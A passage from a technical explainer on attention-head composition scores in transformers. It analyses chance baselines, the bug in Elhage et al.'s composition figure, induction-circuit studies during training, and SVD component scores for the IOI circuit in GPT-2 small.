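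Every term of the weighted average has this same expected value, so the expected squared score is 1/d, whatever the gains and whatever the width of the heads. Its square root is the chance level:

1/√d = 1/√768 ≈ 0.036 for GPT-2 small

This value is a root mean square. The mean score is slightly lower, at about 0.029 if both heads have a single channel and almost exactly 0.036 if both have 64 equal channels.

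The constant that Elhage and colleagues subtract from their scores estimates the chance level. Their models typically have 12 heads of width 64 and a stream of width 768, which makes the constant about 0.036. They also trained a model with 32 heads of width 128 and a stream of width 4,096, where the chance level is 0.016. A raw score of 0.04 is therefore close to chance in the narrower models but two and a half times chance in the wider one.

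Multiplying the squared score by d gives the average squared cosine as a multiple of its chance value, which lets us compare models of different widths. In GPT-2 small, a score of 0.072 means the average squared cosine is four times its chance value, and a score of 0.1 means it is nearly eight times.

The score rises when the reading head favours the writing head's directions over all others, so a score at chance level doesn't mean that little gets through. For example, a matrix that passed on the whole residual stream unchanged would receive everything that any head writes, but it would score exactly 1/√d with every writing head because its gain is the same in all d directions. No head of width 64 can have such a matrix, but the same logic applies to real heads.

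Scores below the chance level mean that the strong input directions of one head overlap little with the strong output directions of the other. A 768-dimensional space has ample room for this, since it can hold twelve 64-dimensional subspaces with no overlap. Elhage and colleagues say that most heads in their two-layer model compose much less than random matrices. That remark accompanied the figure with the mistaken norm, and the corrected figure shows more composition, so the remark may overstate how low the scores are.

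Random orientation is also a doubtful model of unrelated trained heads. Elhage and colleagues found that, in models with a wide stream, the token embeddings, and the unembeddings that turn the final stream vector into predictions, were concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions. Heads that process token identity probably use those dimensions more than the rest. If two heads used only the same 200 dimensions of GPT-2 small's stream, and had random directions within them, their expected score would be 1/√200, or 0.071. This is about twice the usual chance level, even though the two heads share nothing beyond those dimensions.

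### Heads with 64 equal channels

How far a score can rise above chance depends on the gains. If two heads each have 64 channels with equal gain, every pair of directions has weight 1/64², so the squared score is the mean of the 4,096 squared cosines.

If the two heads use identical subspaces, each output direction lies entirely within the space that the reading head reads. Its squared cosines with the 64 input directions then add up to 1. The 64 output directions together contribute 64, so the squared score is 64/64² = 1/64, and the score is

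1/√d_head = 1/√64 = 0.125

This is the highest value such heads can reach. Reaching it requires the subspaces to match, but not the individual directions. When the gains are equal, the SVD doesn't determine the individual directions, because any rotation of them within the subspace gives an equally valid decomposition.

Now suppose that the two heads share one perfectly aligned direction and are otherwise random. The shared direction contributes 1 to the sum. The other 63 directions of each head lie in the remaining 767 dimensions, so together they contribute 63²/767 = 5.17 on average. The squared score is 6.17/4,096, and the score is 0.039, compared with 0.036 for no shared direction. The same calculation for larger numbers of shared directions gives:

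| Shared directions | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 0.039 |
| 8 | 0.054 |
| 16 | 0.068 |
| 32 | 0.090 |
| 64 | 0.125 |

These values come from arithmetic on idealised heads, not from measurements of a model. They suggest that the score can easily miss a narrow connection. One direction is enough to carry a simple signal, such as a mark that a token ends a proper noun, but here it is one term among 4,096. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) splits heads by their SVD instead of averaging over all the directions, which made it possible to predict known interactions from the weights.

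If all heads had equal gains and random directions, a rise of 0.003 would still be easy to detect. Yamagiwa and colleagues derive an approximate normal distribution for the overlap between random subspaces. Converted to composition scores, this distribution has the same mean of 0.036 and a standard deviation of about 0.0004. The highest of 9,504 random scores would be around 0.037, so a pair with one shared direction would stand out at 0.039. In a trained model, however, two heads that favour the same 200 dimensions would score far above both values.

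The score depends more on the heads' gain along a shared direction than on the fact that they share it. If two heads share only one direction, and each head's gain on it is 2.65 times its gain on each of the other 63 channels, that direction accounts for a tenth of each head's total squared gain. The expected score is then 0.105, compared with 0.039 when the gains are all equal.

### Heads with one dominant channel

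At the other extreme, when each head has one channel so strong that the rest hardly count, the score is the absolute cosine of the angle between two directions. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between random directions is roughly normal with mean zero and standard deviation 0.036, so scores two or three times the chance level are not unusual.

Much larger values turn up when there are many pairs. If the 9,504 pairs of GPT-2 small are treated as independent draws, about one should lie more than 3.88 standard deviations from zero, which corresponds to a score of 0.14. About 50 pairs would score above 0.1. The top 20 scores would range from about 0.14 down to about 0.11, and none would reflect anything the model had learned. This is also a calculation from stated assumptions, and no trained model has only heads of this kind.

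The top score from chance alone is therefore higher than 0.125, the score for two heads with equal gains and identical subspaces. The chance level is the same in both cases because the expected squared score doesn't depend on the gains, though the spread around it does.

Most heads lie somewhere between these extremes. A convenient way to place them is the effective number of channels,

N = 1 / Σ_i r_i²

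The effective number of channels, N, is 64 for a head with 64 equal gains and 1 for a head with a single channel. The toy writing head, with gains 3 and 1, has N = 1.22, so it behaves almost like a head with one channel. Two heads with the same gains can score at most 1/√N. For randomly oriented heads with effective numbers N and N′, the standard deviation of the squared score is about √(2/(N N′)) times its mean. If two heads with the same gains each have 64 effective channels, the standard deviation is about 2% of the mean and the maximum score is 0.125. With 10 effective channels each, these rise to about 14% and 0.316.

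Using one cut-off for all pairs therefore makes little sense. A better approach would be to keep both heads' gains fixed, randomly rotate one head's directions many times, and see where the actual score falls among the resulting scores. This would separate unusual alignment from unusual gains, but it would still treat all directions in the residual stream as if they were used equally.

GPT-2 has heads of both types, at least on the QK side. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* compares the spectrum of each QK matrix with that of a random matrix. The spectrum of head 6 in layer 7 is close to the random baseline, whereas a few large values dominate the spectrum of head 0 in layer 1. The paper interprets such outliers as marking directions in query-key space that were learned and reinforced during training. The largest singular values are in the earliest layers.

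Even a random QK matrix doesn't have exactly equal gains, but with GPT-2 small's dimensions its effective number of channels is about 55, so the equal-gain calculation is a fair approximation for a head like the one in layer 7. The same high Q- or K-composition score would be weaker evidence of a learned connection for the head in layer 1, because random alignment with a few dominant directions can produce it more easily. How much weaker also depends on the writing head's OV matrix, because the formula treats its gains the same way as those of the QK matrix.

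### Starting from requirements

The formula could also come last, after a decision about what a measure of composition should do. Three requirements seem natural:

1. The measure is 1 exactly when M sends none of the writing head's outputs to zero, apart from the zero vector itself.
2. The measure is 0 exactly when M sends all of them to zero.
3. In between, it rises smoothly as the overlap grows.

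A simple candidate is the fraction of the writing head's output dimensions that M doesn't lose:

1 − dim(outputs of W_OV that M sends to zero) / dim(outputs of W_OV)

In the toy example, the candidate gives 0.5 for reader A, which loses e2, and 1 for reader B, which loses nothing. The composition score ranks the two readers in the opposite order. The candidate meets the requirements for 0 and 1, and it never falls as the overlap grows. But it changes in steps, because each dimension is either lost or not.

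Counting dimensions is also useless for real heads. In GPT-2 small, the 64 dimensions that one head writes and the 704 that another discards add up to exactly 768, so the two subspaces generally share only the zero vector. Practically every pair of heads would score 1, including pairs with random weights. A learned weight matrix almost never multiplies a direction by exactly zero. It multiplies it by a small number instead, and the count is the same whether that number is small or large.

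This argument assumes that a head's weight matrices have full rank. Yamagiwa and colleagues estimated the ranks from the singular values and found the assumption reasonably well supported. Preliminary work by Nick Turner and Jack Strand supports it for the openly released language models GPT-Neo and GPT-J.

The composition score is 0 when the second head reads nothing that the first head writes, but it isn't necessarily 1 when the second head reads everything the first writes. For example, two heads with 64 equally strong channels and identical subspaces score only 0.125, even though no information is lost between them. Dropping the requirement for 1 allows the score to vary continuously with the weights and distinguish a weak connection from a strong one.

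### A tighter denominator

Turner and Strand proposed a way to restore a meaningful maximum. They keep the norm of the product but divide it by the largest value that it could take given the two heads' gains:

‖M W_OV‖_F / √(Σ_i α_i² β_i²)

Here both lists of gains are sorted from largest to smallest, so the strongest channel of one head is paired with the strongest channel of the other, and so on.

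A table of the squared cosines, with a row for each input direction a_i and a column for each output direction b_j, shows why this is the maximum. Each row and column adds up to at most 1, because the squared components of a unit vector along perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. The squared norm of the product is the sum of the entries, each multiplied by α_i² β_j². Given these limits, the sum is largest when each input direction lines up completely with the output direction whose gain has the same rank.

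The adjusted score is therefore 1 when two heads use the same directions in the same order of importance. If the nonzero gains within each head are all different, this is the only way to reach 1. If the reading head has equal gains, the score is 1 whenever its subspace contains everything the writing head writes.

In the toy example, the largest possible norm for either reader is √(9 × 9 + 1 × 1) = √82, or 9.06. The ordinary denominator is √10 × √10 = 10, so the ordinary score has a ceiling of 0.906. The table adds a reader C, which has equal gains on e1 and e2:

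| Reading head | Dimensions shared | Composition score | Ceiling | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: gain 3 on e1, 1 on e3 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.906 | 0.994 |
| B: gain 1 on e1, 3 on e2 | 2 | 0.424 | 0.906 | 0.469 |
| C: equal gains on e1 and e2 | 2 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1.000 |

The new denominator depends only on a reader's gains. Readers A and B have the same gains, so it rescales both scores by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. Reader A's adjusted score is 0.994, so the change does not address the objection that reader A scores too high for a head that shares one dimension. Reader C, which had scored below reader A, now scores above it. Reader C receives everything the writing head writes, but its equal gains had kept its ordinary score down.

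The adjustment also can't change whether a pair of heads scores higher on Q- or K-composition. Both calculations use the same QK matrix, transposed in one of them, and transposing a matrix doesn't change its gains.

This takes little computation. The squared gains of W_OV are the nonzero eigenvalues of the 64 by 64 matrix (W_Oᵀ W_O)(W_V W_Vᵀ), whose trace already gives the ordinary denominator. A script can compute them once per head.

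The more serious drawback is that the adjusted score has a different chance level for different pairs. The ordinary score's chance level is the same for all pairs, but its ceiling varies with the gains, so dividing by the ceiling fixes the maximum at 1 and makes the chance level vary. Two randomly oriented heads with 64 equal channels have an adjusted score of 0.036/0.125, or 0.29, while two with one dominant channel each typically have a score of 0.036. A ranking by adjusted score would therefore tend to put heads with evenly spread gains at the top even if training had not aligned them.

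## Finding the induction circuit in two-layer models

Elhage and colleagues first used the composition score on a model small enough to check the results in other ways. The model had two layers of attention heads and no MLPs, so only the first-layer heads could change the residual stream before the second layer read it. With 12 heads per layer, such a model has 144 pairs of first-layer and second-layer heads, and each pair has three scores.

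"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports significant scores only for K-composition, and only for pairs that include the same first-layer head. That head attends mainly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the token two positions back. The second-layer heads that read from it are the induction heads.

They concluded that most of the other heads work alone. A single head can learn what they call skip-trigrams. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", the head makes "mind" more likely. On this view, the two-layer model is mostly a collection of skip-trigrams, larger than a one-layer model can hold, plus the induction circuit, which a one-layer model can't have. They speculated that during training a few induction heads had outcompeted some potential skip-trigram heads, but no other kind of composition had.

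These statements were based on a figure that a software error had distorted. The induction circuit finding still held after the correction, and much of the evidence for it came from tests that don't use the composition score.

### Checks that do not use the score

The score had picked out some second-layer heads but didn't show what they do, so Elhage and colleagues looked at where these heads attended in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector at the source, because a head with no relevant token to attend to often attends to a default token whose value vector is small. The heads often attended to an earlier occurrence of the token that was about to come next, for instance within the name "Dursley", which the model splits into several tokens.

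A head's behavior on one well-known paragraph is weak evidence of how it behaves in general, so the heads were also tested on a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary and repeated three times. They still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current token. When there is no earlier copy, such heads attend to the special token at the start of the text and contribute almost nothing.

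This test establishes what the heads do, but a head could do it by some other mechanism than reading from a previous-token head. The proposed mechanism makes two predictions about the weights. If W_E is the embedding matrix and W_U the unembedding matrix, they concern these products:

- W_Eᵀ W_QK′ W_OV W_E, the K-composition term written in terms of tokens, should give high attention scores when the tokens on both sides are the same.
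- W_U W_OV′ W_E, the path from an attended token to the model's predictions, should make that same token more likely.

Each of these matrices has a row and a column for every token in a vocabulary of about 50,000, which is too many entries to inspect. Elhage and colleagues summarised the matrices by their eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only stretches or flips, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. In the second matrix, a positive eigenvalue means some combination of tokens makes that same combination more likely. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many that are complex numbers. Elhage and colleagues plotted each head by how positive its eigenvalues were for the two matrices, and all the induction heads were in the extreme corner where both sets are positive.

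"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" doesn't treat positive eigenvalues as proof of copying. The eigenvectors needn't be orthogonal, so a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still make some tokens less likely to follow themselves. At best, the eigenvalues show copying on average. Positive eigenvalues are also common in the OV matrix, which measures copying. In a one-layer model, which has no induction heads, 10 of the 12 heads showed significant copying by this measure. Positive eigenvalues in the QK matrix are therefore stronger evidence of induction, because matching a token with an earlier copy of itself through another head is specific to induction.

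This check looks circular because they chose the heads for their large K-composition and then found the positive eigenvalues of the K-composition term remarkable. They answer that a large score doesn't indicate the sign of the eigenvalues, so it gave no reason to expect positive ones. The selection didn't favour the second result either, since the K-composition score doesn't use the induction head's value or output weights.

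### Removing V-composition

Elhage and colleagues had found no single pair with significant V-composition, but 144 weak virtual heads could still matter together. Researchers usually test a component's importance by setting its output to zero and measuring how much worse the model predicts. This doesn't work for a virtual head, because its output never exists separately in the running model. They got around this by running the model several times:

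1. In the first run, they save every head's attention pattern. All later runs use these saved patterns.
2. In the second run, they save each head's output but add nothing to the stream. The loss (the prediction error) is that of the embedding alone, and the saved outputs are what the heads produce when they read only the embedding.
3. In the third run, they add the outputs saved in the second run in place of the new ones. The model now has the contribution of every single head, but no head's output depends on what another head wrote.
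4. In the fourth run, they add the outputs saved in the third run. These include what second-layer heads read from first-layer heads, so a two-layer model is complete again.

The difference in loss between the third and fourth runs is the combined effect of all the virtual heads, and it was small. Because the attention patterns stay fixed, the procedure removes only V-composition and leaves Q- and K-composition intact. Elhage and colleagues mention that variants of the procedure could isolate Q- and K-composition. They also expect virtual heads to matter more in larger models, where the number of possible virtual heads grows much faster than the number of heads.

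### The reordered product

The error was in a library Elhage and colleagues had written to multiply long chains of narrow matrices quickly. The library saved time by moving a factor from one end of a product to the other. This preserves the trace and the nonzero eigenvalues, but it can change the Frobenius norm, and the library also did it when computing that norm. In a correction to the paper, they suggest that the programmer may have applied the rule for eigenvalues to singular values.

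Two 2 by 2 matrices are enough to show the difference. Let E11 have a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and let E12 have a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere. Then

E11 E12 = E12, with norm 1

E12 E11 = 0, with norm 0

Both products have trace zero and no nonzero eigenvalues, so the shortcut gives the correct trace and eigenvalues. The norms differ because E12 has a singular value of 1 and the zero matrix has no nonzero singular values.

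For K-composition, the intended numerator was

‖W_Q′ᵀ W_K′ W_O W_V‖_F

and the library computed either ‖W_K′ W_O W_V W_Q′ᵀ‖_F or ‖W_V W_Q′ᵀ W_K′ W_O‖_F. The Q- and V-composition scores had the same fault.

In the intended product, W_Q′ and W_V are at opposite ends. The reordering puts them next to each other, and the factor W_V W_Q′ᵀ compares what the writing head picks up at its source with what the reading head's queries use. The faulty score is therefore high only if the reading head's keys use what the writing head writes, as in the real score, and the reading head's queries use the same kind of information that the writing head picks up.

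An induction circuit satisfies both conditions because it matches the current token, in the query, with the token that the previous-token head copied. Other useful connections needn't satisfy the second condition. For example, a head that marks the end of a proper noun for later heads to use in their keys might read quite different information from what those heads have in their queries.

The earlier hand-computed example shows the effect. The writing head copies axis 2 of its source to axis 1 of the stream, where the keys read it, and the K-composition score is 0.283. The queries use axes 1 and 3, not axis 2, so the reordered product is zero. If the first row of W_V changes from (0, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 0), the writing head copies axis 1 to axis 1 instead. The correct score is still 0.283, but the faulty score, if its denominator stays correct, rises from 0 to 0.283 because the queries use axis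 1.

The library had accidentally computed something closer to a detector for induction circuits than a general measure of composition. Elhage and colleagues call the result "something quite interesting".

The corrected figure still shows K-composition between the previous-token head and the induction heads, and this composition is as important as before. The figure mainly adds that two of the induction heads also read from a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. This fits the circuits with two earlier heads already seen in other two-layer models.

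### Claims that depended on the figure

Elhage and colleagues say the error affected only this diagram, but several statements in their text relied on the diagram. The checks described above give separate evidence for some of those statements.

| Statement in the original text | After the correction |
|---|---|
| The induction heads K-compose with a previous-token head | Still holds |
| Only one first-layer head composes significantly | No longer holds, since two induction heads also read from another head |
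| V-composition is insignificant | The ablation supports this without using the score |
| Q-composition is insignificant | No separate test supports this |
| Most heads take no part in substantive composition | Overstated to some degree, since the corrected figure shows more composition |
| Most heads compose much less than random matrices | Unreliable as a statement about composition |

The meaning of the remark about random matrices depends on how they computed the random baseline. If they used the same library, they compared one reordered product with another. The remark would then be about how well queries and values match, and most pairs of heads have no reason to match in this way. If they computed the baseline correctly, the comparison was unfair because only the trained heads' products were reordered. For random heads of width 64 in a stream of width 768, the reordering makes the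 numerator smaller by a factor of about √12, or 3.5, so even a pair with random weights would have seemed to compose far less than the baseline. Either way, the remark does not show that trained heads avoid each other's outputs.

The error also bears on the charge of circularity, because the faulty score was less neutral than the intended one. The reordered product has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the intended product, and a matrix with a small Frobenius norm can't have large eigenvalues. By selecting heads with a high faulty score, Elhage and colleagues therefore favoured pairs whose K-composition term could have large eigenvalues, so finding large ones would have been little surprise. But they found that the eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive, and the faulty norm ignores signs just as the correct one does, so their answer to the objection is still valid. The error didn't affect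 the eigenvalues themselves, since the shortcut is valid for them.

### A rerun on another model

In 2026, Yamagiwa and colleagues ran the same experiment on attn-only-2l, a two-layer attention-only model available in TransformerLens. They rated each head by how strongly it acts as a previous-token head or an induction head and marked the top two of each kind. They then computed the K-composition score and the Projection Kernel, which ignores the gains, for all pairs.

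The Projection Kernel was large for exactly two pairs of heads, each made up of a previous-token head and the top induction head. The composition score was large for one of these pairs but small for the other, and it was also relatively higher for many other pairs. Yamagiwa and colleagues conclude that the Projection Kernel captures the relationship between previous-token heads and induction heads more clearly than the composition score does.

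The Projection Kernel gives a clearer picture, but not necessarily a more accurate one. The faulty figure from 2021 was also clearer than its correction, because it filtered out real composition. Some of the extra values that Yamagiwa and colleagues describe as noise could be other kinds of connections. They could equally come from chance alignment between a few dominant channels, which raises the composition score more easily than it raises the Projection Kernel.

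The low score for the second pair is just as ambiguous. The two measures can disagree in this way if the previous-token head writes to a subspace that the induction head's keys use, but one or both heads have most of their gain in other subspaces. The induction head may then make little use of the overlap. Labels based on what each head does on its own can't show whether the score missed a connection or correctly rated it as weak. A direct test would be to remove the second previous-token head's output from the induction head's keys and measure how much the induction head's attention changes.

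The labels are also an imperfect standard for judging the Projection Kernel. Two previous-token heads and two induction heads make four pairs, and the Projection Kernel is small for both pairs that include the second induction head. That head may get its information from elsewhere, or it may only weakly fit the label.

### Scores during training

Following one pair of heads through training avoids some of the problems of comparing different pairs. The weights are random before training, so every pair starts close to the chance level, and later scores show how far the pair has moved from it. But a pair's gains can also change during training, so a rising score may mean that the heads' directions have become more aligned or that more of their gain is now on a direction they already shared.

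Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked K-composition scores while training a two-layer attention-only model with about 3 million parameters. The model's residual stream has 256 dimensions, so the chance level for the scores is 1/√256, or 0.0625. They divided training into stages using the local learning coefficient, an estimate of how much the weights can vary without increasing the loss. Each stage ends where the estimate temporarily levels off.

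| Stage | Training steps | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens, and the use of position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and predictions improve later in a text |
| LM5 | from 17,000 | No significant change found |

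The induction circuit in this model consists of four heads. Numbering layers and heads from zero, 0:1 and 0:4 become previous-token heads, and 1:6 and 1:7 become induction heads. Hoogland and colleagues found that these heads begin to compose in stage LM2, but 1:6 and 1:7 don't start to behave like induction heads on random sequences until LM4, at least 2,000 steps later. In later stages, their K-composition with other first-layer heads falls.

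Hoogland and colleagues interpret this as the circuit's foundations appearing before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. The order of events is clear for the induction heads but less clear for the previous-token heads. They also report that some first-layer heads attend more to the previous token during LM2, so the composition may have begun at about the same time as the first signs of previous-token attention.

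They also used composition scores to decide which first-layer heads belong to the circuit, so a rise in those heads' scores can't confirm the choice. But a different method leads to the same four heads. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) replaced each head's output in the same model with its average and examined the 1,000 tokens whose predictions worsened most. For these four heads, many of those tokens continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

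Wang and colleagues found that induction head 1:7 forms several thousand training steps before the other, 1:6, which later specialises in patterns common in program code. The start of K-composition in LM2 therefore doesn't reliably predict when a particular induction head will form.

### A second circuit in the same model

Most of the remaining heads in this model are what Wang and colleagues call multigram heads. They help predict common sequences of tokens, including ones with gaps, such as an opening and a closing bracket. Wang and colleagues argue that these heads come to work together across the layers, whereas the original account of two-layer models would have them work alone.

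K-composition scores are part of the evidence. The scores between first-layer and second-layer multigram heads fall during LM2 and begin to rise again in LM4, when the composition between multigram heads and induction heads starts to decrease. Each first-layer multigram head's scores with the different second-layer multigram heads rise and fall almost together.

Wang and colleagues treat this close coupling as a sign of coordination, but part of it could come from how the score is calculated. All the scores of one first-layer head contain the same OV matrix. If training shifts that head's gain towards directions that many later heads read, all its scores rise together, even though only one head has changed. Six curves moving together are therefore weaker evidence of coordination than they would be if the six connections were independent.

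They had other reasons to look for such a circuit. Estimates of how much information each head holds suggested that the first-layer multigram heads were losing some of the simple sequences they had learned. One of these heads, 0:7, mattered for different sequences at step 8,500, but by the end of training, removing it harmed the same bracket patterns as removing the second-layer head 1:5.

The most direct evidence comes from an intervention on sentences with brackets. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads with their averages, but only in the input of 1:5. With nested brackets, this made the model's predictions worse from about the time when the heads appeared to change roles. With brackets that weren't nested, it did some harm during LM4, but little by the end of training. This shows that 1:5 uses the first-layer heads for nested brackets, but not that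 the connection runs through the keys, because the intervention also changed the input to its queries and values.

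## Known interactions in GPT-2 and scores for single components

GPT-2 small is a harder test of the composition score than a two-layer model because it has 9,504 pairs of heads to rank instead of 144, and MLPs sit between its attention layers. To judge the ranking, researchers need pairs of heads whose interaction they have already established by another method. Most of the pairs they have used come from a single circuit.

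### The IOI circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They call the task indirect object identification (IOI), because the missing word, "Mary", is the indirect object. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the correct name to the repeated one 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute most of this ability to 26 attention heads in seven classes. In the example, the circuit works in three steps:

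1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads attend to "went", the token after it, because a previous-token head has marked "went" as following "John". Both kinds of head write the position of the first "John" to the stream.
2. At "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") attend to the second "John" and copy this position.
3. Also at "to", name-mover heads attend to the names and copy them to the output. The output of the S-inhibition heads makes them attend less to "John", which leaves "Mary".

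The other two classes are negative name movers, which make the names they attend to less likely, and backup name movers, which take over if the experimenter removes the regular ones.

The circuit includes all three kinds of composition. Interpretability researchers write 8.6 for head 6 in layer 8, counting both from zero.

| Writing heads | Reading heads | Composition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
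| Previous-token heads | Induction heads | K | 4.11 to 5.5 |
| Duplicate-token and induction heads | S-inhibition heads | V | 3.0 to 7.9 |
| S-inhibition heads | Name movers | Q | 8.6 to 9.9 |

These claims specify both the heads and the input they affect, so other researchers can use them to test new methods, as *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) does.

Wang and colleagues found the connections by path patching. To test whether a head feeds the name movers' queries, they ran the model on an IOI sentence but replaced that head's contribution to those queries with the one from a run on a similar sentence with three unrelated names. If the model then favoured the correct name by a smaller margin, the connection mattered. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 had a large effect. When they patched all four together, the name movers attended more to the first "John".

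The evidence for V-composition is similar. The S-inhibition heads write the position of the first "John" but attend mostly to the second, so they must get the position from what earlier heads wrote at the second. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads with their output on sentences where the position was different. This reduced the model's margin at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the names but not the positions had less than 8% of that effect.

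The circuit is an imperfect reference for checking composition scores. It accounts for 87% of the model's margin, but Wang and colleagues found sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model very differently, so it is probably incomplete. Path patching also includes routes that pass through MLPs, whereas the composition score measures only the direct route. A pair in the circuit could therefore have a low score because an MLP carries part of the signal. Wang and colleagues also didn't check the weights for K-composition in the induction heads.

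### Whole heads score poorly

Merullo and colleagues first applied the composition score to whole heads, and found that pairs known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. They show this only briefly, with plots for head 7.9 in which the other heads of the circuit don't stand out. Yamagiwa and colleagues later tested several measures on heads labelled by class, and found that many of the highest whole-head scores link heads outside the IOI classes. Those heads may well compose for some other purpose, so the low scores of the known pairs are stronger evidence against the score.

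Merullo and colleagues also say that earlier work found the score extremely noisy in larger models. They cite *What needs to go right for an induction head?* by Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), but the model in that paper is tiny, with two layers of eight heads each, no MLPs and a 64-dimensional residual stream. It was trained on short sequences of images and labels rather than ordinary text.

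Singh and colleagues also used a simplified score that compares W_O with W_K′ or W_V′ and leaves out the heads' other weights. They checked it against ablations in which they left only one head active in each layer and measured how often the model still gave the right label. In these ablations, three previous-token heads in the first layer each supported at least one of the strongest induction heads. The best pair, first-layer head 2 with second-layer head 3, reached 90% accuracy.

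The simplified score recovered the most prominent connections, which were K-composition from first-layer head 2 to two induction heads and V-composition from first-layer head 6 to one of those induction heads. Singh and colleagues still found the scores "way noisier" than the ablations and harder to interpret.

Chance alone would produce some of this noise in such a narrow model. Eight heads sharing 64 dimensions would normally have a width of 8 each. If their gains are equal and their directions random, their scores vary around the chance level of 0.125 with a standard deviation of about 8%, compared with about 1% in GPT-2 small. The result is therefore weak evidence about larger models, and the case against whole-head scores in GPT-2 small depends on the work of Merullo and Yamagiwa and their colleagues.

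### Scoring one component at a time

Merullo and colleagues suspected that two heads communicate through only a few directions, and that the score for the whole head hides these among all the others. Their remedy has three steps:

1. Compute the SVD of the writing head's OV matrix. In GPT-2 small this splits the matrix into 64 components, one for each channel. Component j is C_j = β_j b_j q_jᵀ, where β_j is the gain, b_j the output direction and q_j the input direction.
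2. Put C_j in place of W_OV in the composition score.
3. Do this for all 64 components and look for any that score far above the rest.

A component acts like a writing head with a single channel, so its gain cancels and only the reading head's gain along b_j matters:

score_j = ‖M b_j‖ / ‖M‖_F

With w_j for component j's share of the writing head's squared gain, the score of the whole head is

score² = Σ_j w_j score_j²

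If one component scores highly but has a small share, it has little effect on the whole-head score because the other 63 dominate. Even a component with an average share is hard to detect this way. For two heads with equal gains and one shared direction, the whole-head score was 0.039, barely above the chance level of 0.036, while the component along the shared direction scored 0.125.

The disadvantage is that the score no longer reflects the writing head's gain, so a direction that the head hardly writes to can score as high as its strongest one. A high component score shows that the reading head is sensitive to a direction, but a separate test is needed to show that the writing head uses it.

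Merullo and colleagues number the components from zero in order of decreasing gain, so 8.6.2 is the third strongest component of head 8.6. Its score with the name mover 9.9 is five standard deviations above the average for head 8.6's components. This is large for a set of 64, where no component can be more than about 7.9 standard deviations above the mean if the standard deviation includes the outlier itself. Each of the other three S-inhibition heads also has a single component that dominates in this way.

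The V-composition test compared the duplicate-token head 3.0 with one component of an S-inhibition head, 7.9.6. Between two single components, the score is the absolute cosine between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. Components 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 scored far above the other components of head 3.0. On long sequences of random tokens, the head's output along these two directions also separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well.

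None of the components named here is the strongest in its head, and component 7.9.6 is only the seventh strongest. The whole-head score therefore gives most weight to directions that have little to do with these connections.

### Removing and replacing components

Merullo and colleagues tested whether the components matter when the model runs by deleting them one at a time. They set a component's gain to zero, rebuilt the head's value and output weights from the remaining components, and ran the edited model on IOI sentences. They measured an inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. The score is 1 if all the attention goes to the correct name and 0 if the two names get equal attention. It averages about 0.7 in the unedited model.

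Deleting the component with the highest composition score generally lowered the inhibition score by 7–14%, except in head 7.3, where changing that head alone had little effect. Reductions of this size are plausible for a real channel, because each edit removes one direction from one of four heads that do similar work. Merullo and colleagues also deleted the other components and found that each head's effect was mostly concentrated in one or two components.

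They also did the reverse and kept only one component in each S-inhibition head. The inhibition score was still about 0.3 when they kept the component that composes most strongly with head 9.9, but it fell to 0.04 when they kept the component with the largest gain. This is the clearest evidence that the weights contain information about the connection beyond the size of the gains.

However, the deletions don't isolate Q-composition. Removing a component from a head's OV matrix removes that component's output at every position and for every later part of the model, so the effect on head 9.9 could run partly through its keys or through another head. The evidence that the S-inhibition heads act on the queries comes from the path patching by Wang and colleagues.

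In another experiment, Merullo and colleagues replaced the whole output of an S-inhibition head with a multiple of one component's output direction. They used 200 IOI sentences, half with the correct name first and half with the repeated name first. Scaling component 8.10.1 in one direction made head 9.9 avoid the first name, and scaling it in the other made it avoid the second, regardless of which name was correct. The replacement vector doesn't depend on the sentence, so the component must carry position rather than a name. Components outside the channel and randomly chosen heads didn't have this effect.

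Interventions of this kind can mislead, because pushing the model along a chosen direction may change its behaviour through a route that it doesn't normally use. Merullo and colleagues therefore swapped the activity in the channel between pairs of nearly identical sentences and compared the effect with published results for the same test:

| Directions swapped | Reduction in the model's margin | Choice reversed |
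|---|---|---|
| Published baseline | −8% | 0% |
| Inhibition components, found from the weights | 97.5% | 35% |
| One direction optimised for this test | 111.5% | 45.1% |

The components are close to a direction that other researchers found by training directly on the task. This makes it much less likely, though not impossible, that the components' effect is an artefact.

The same components matter outside IOI. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a shopping list followed by the same list in a different order with the last item missing. With three items, the model got the missing one right 64% of the time. Setting three inhibition components to values that made head 9.9 attend to the right position raised this to 86%. The experimenters had to know the answer to choose those values, so the result shows how much the components control which item the model copies, but not that the model could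 find the right values by itself.

### Searching for heads without running the model

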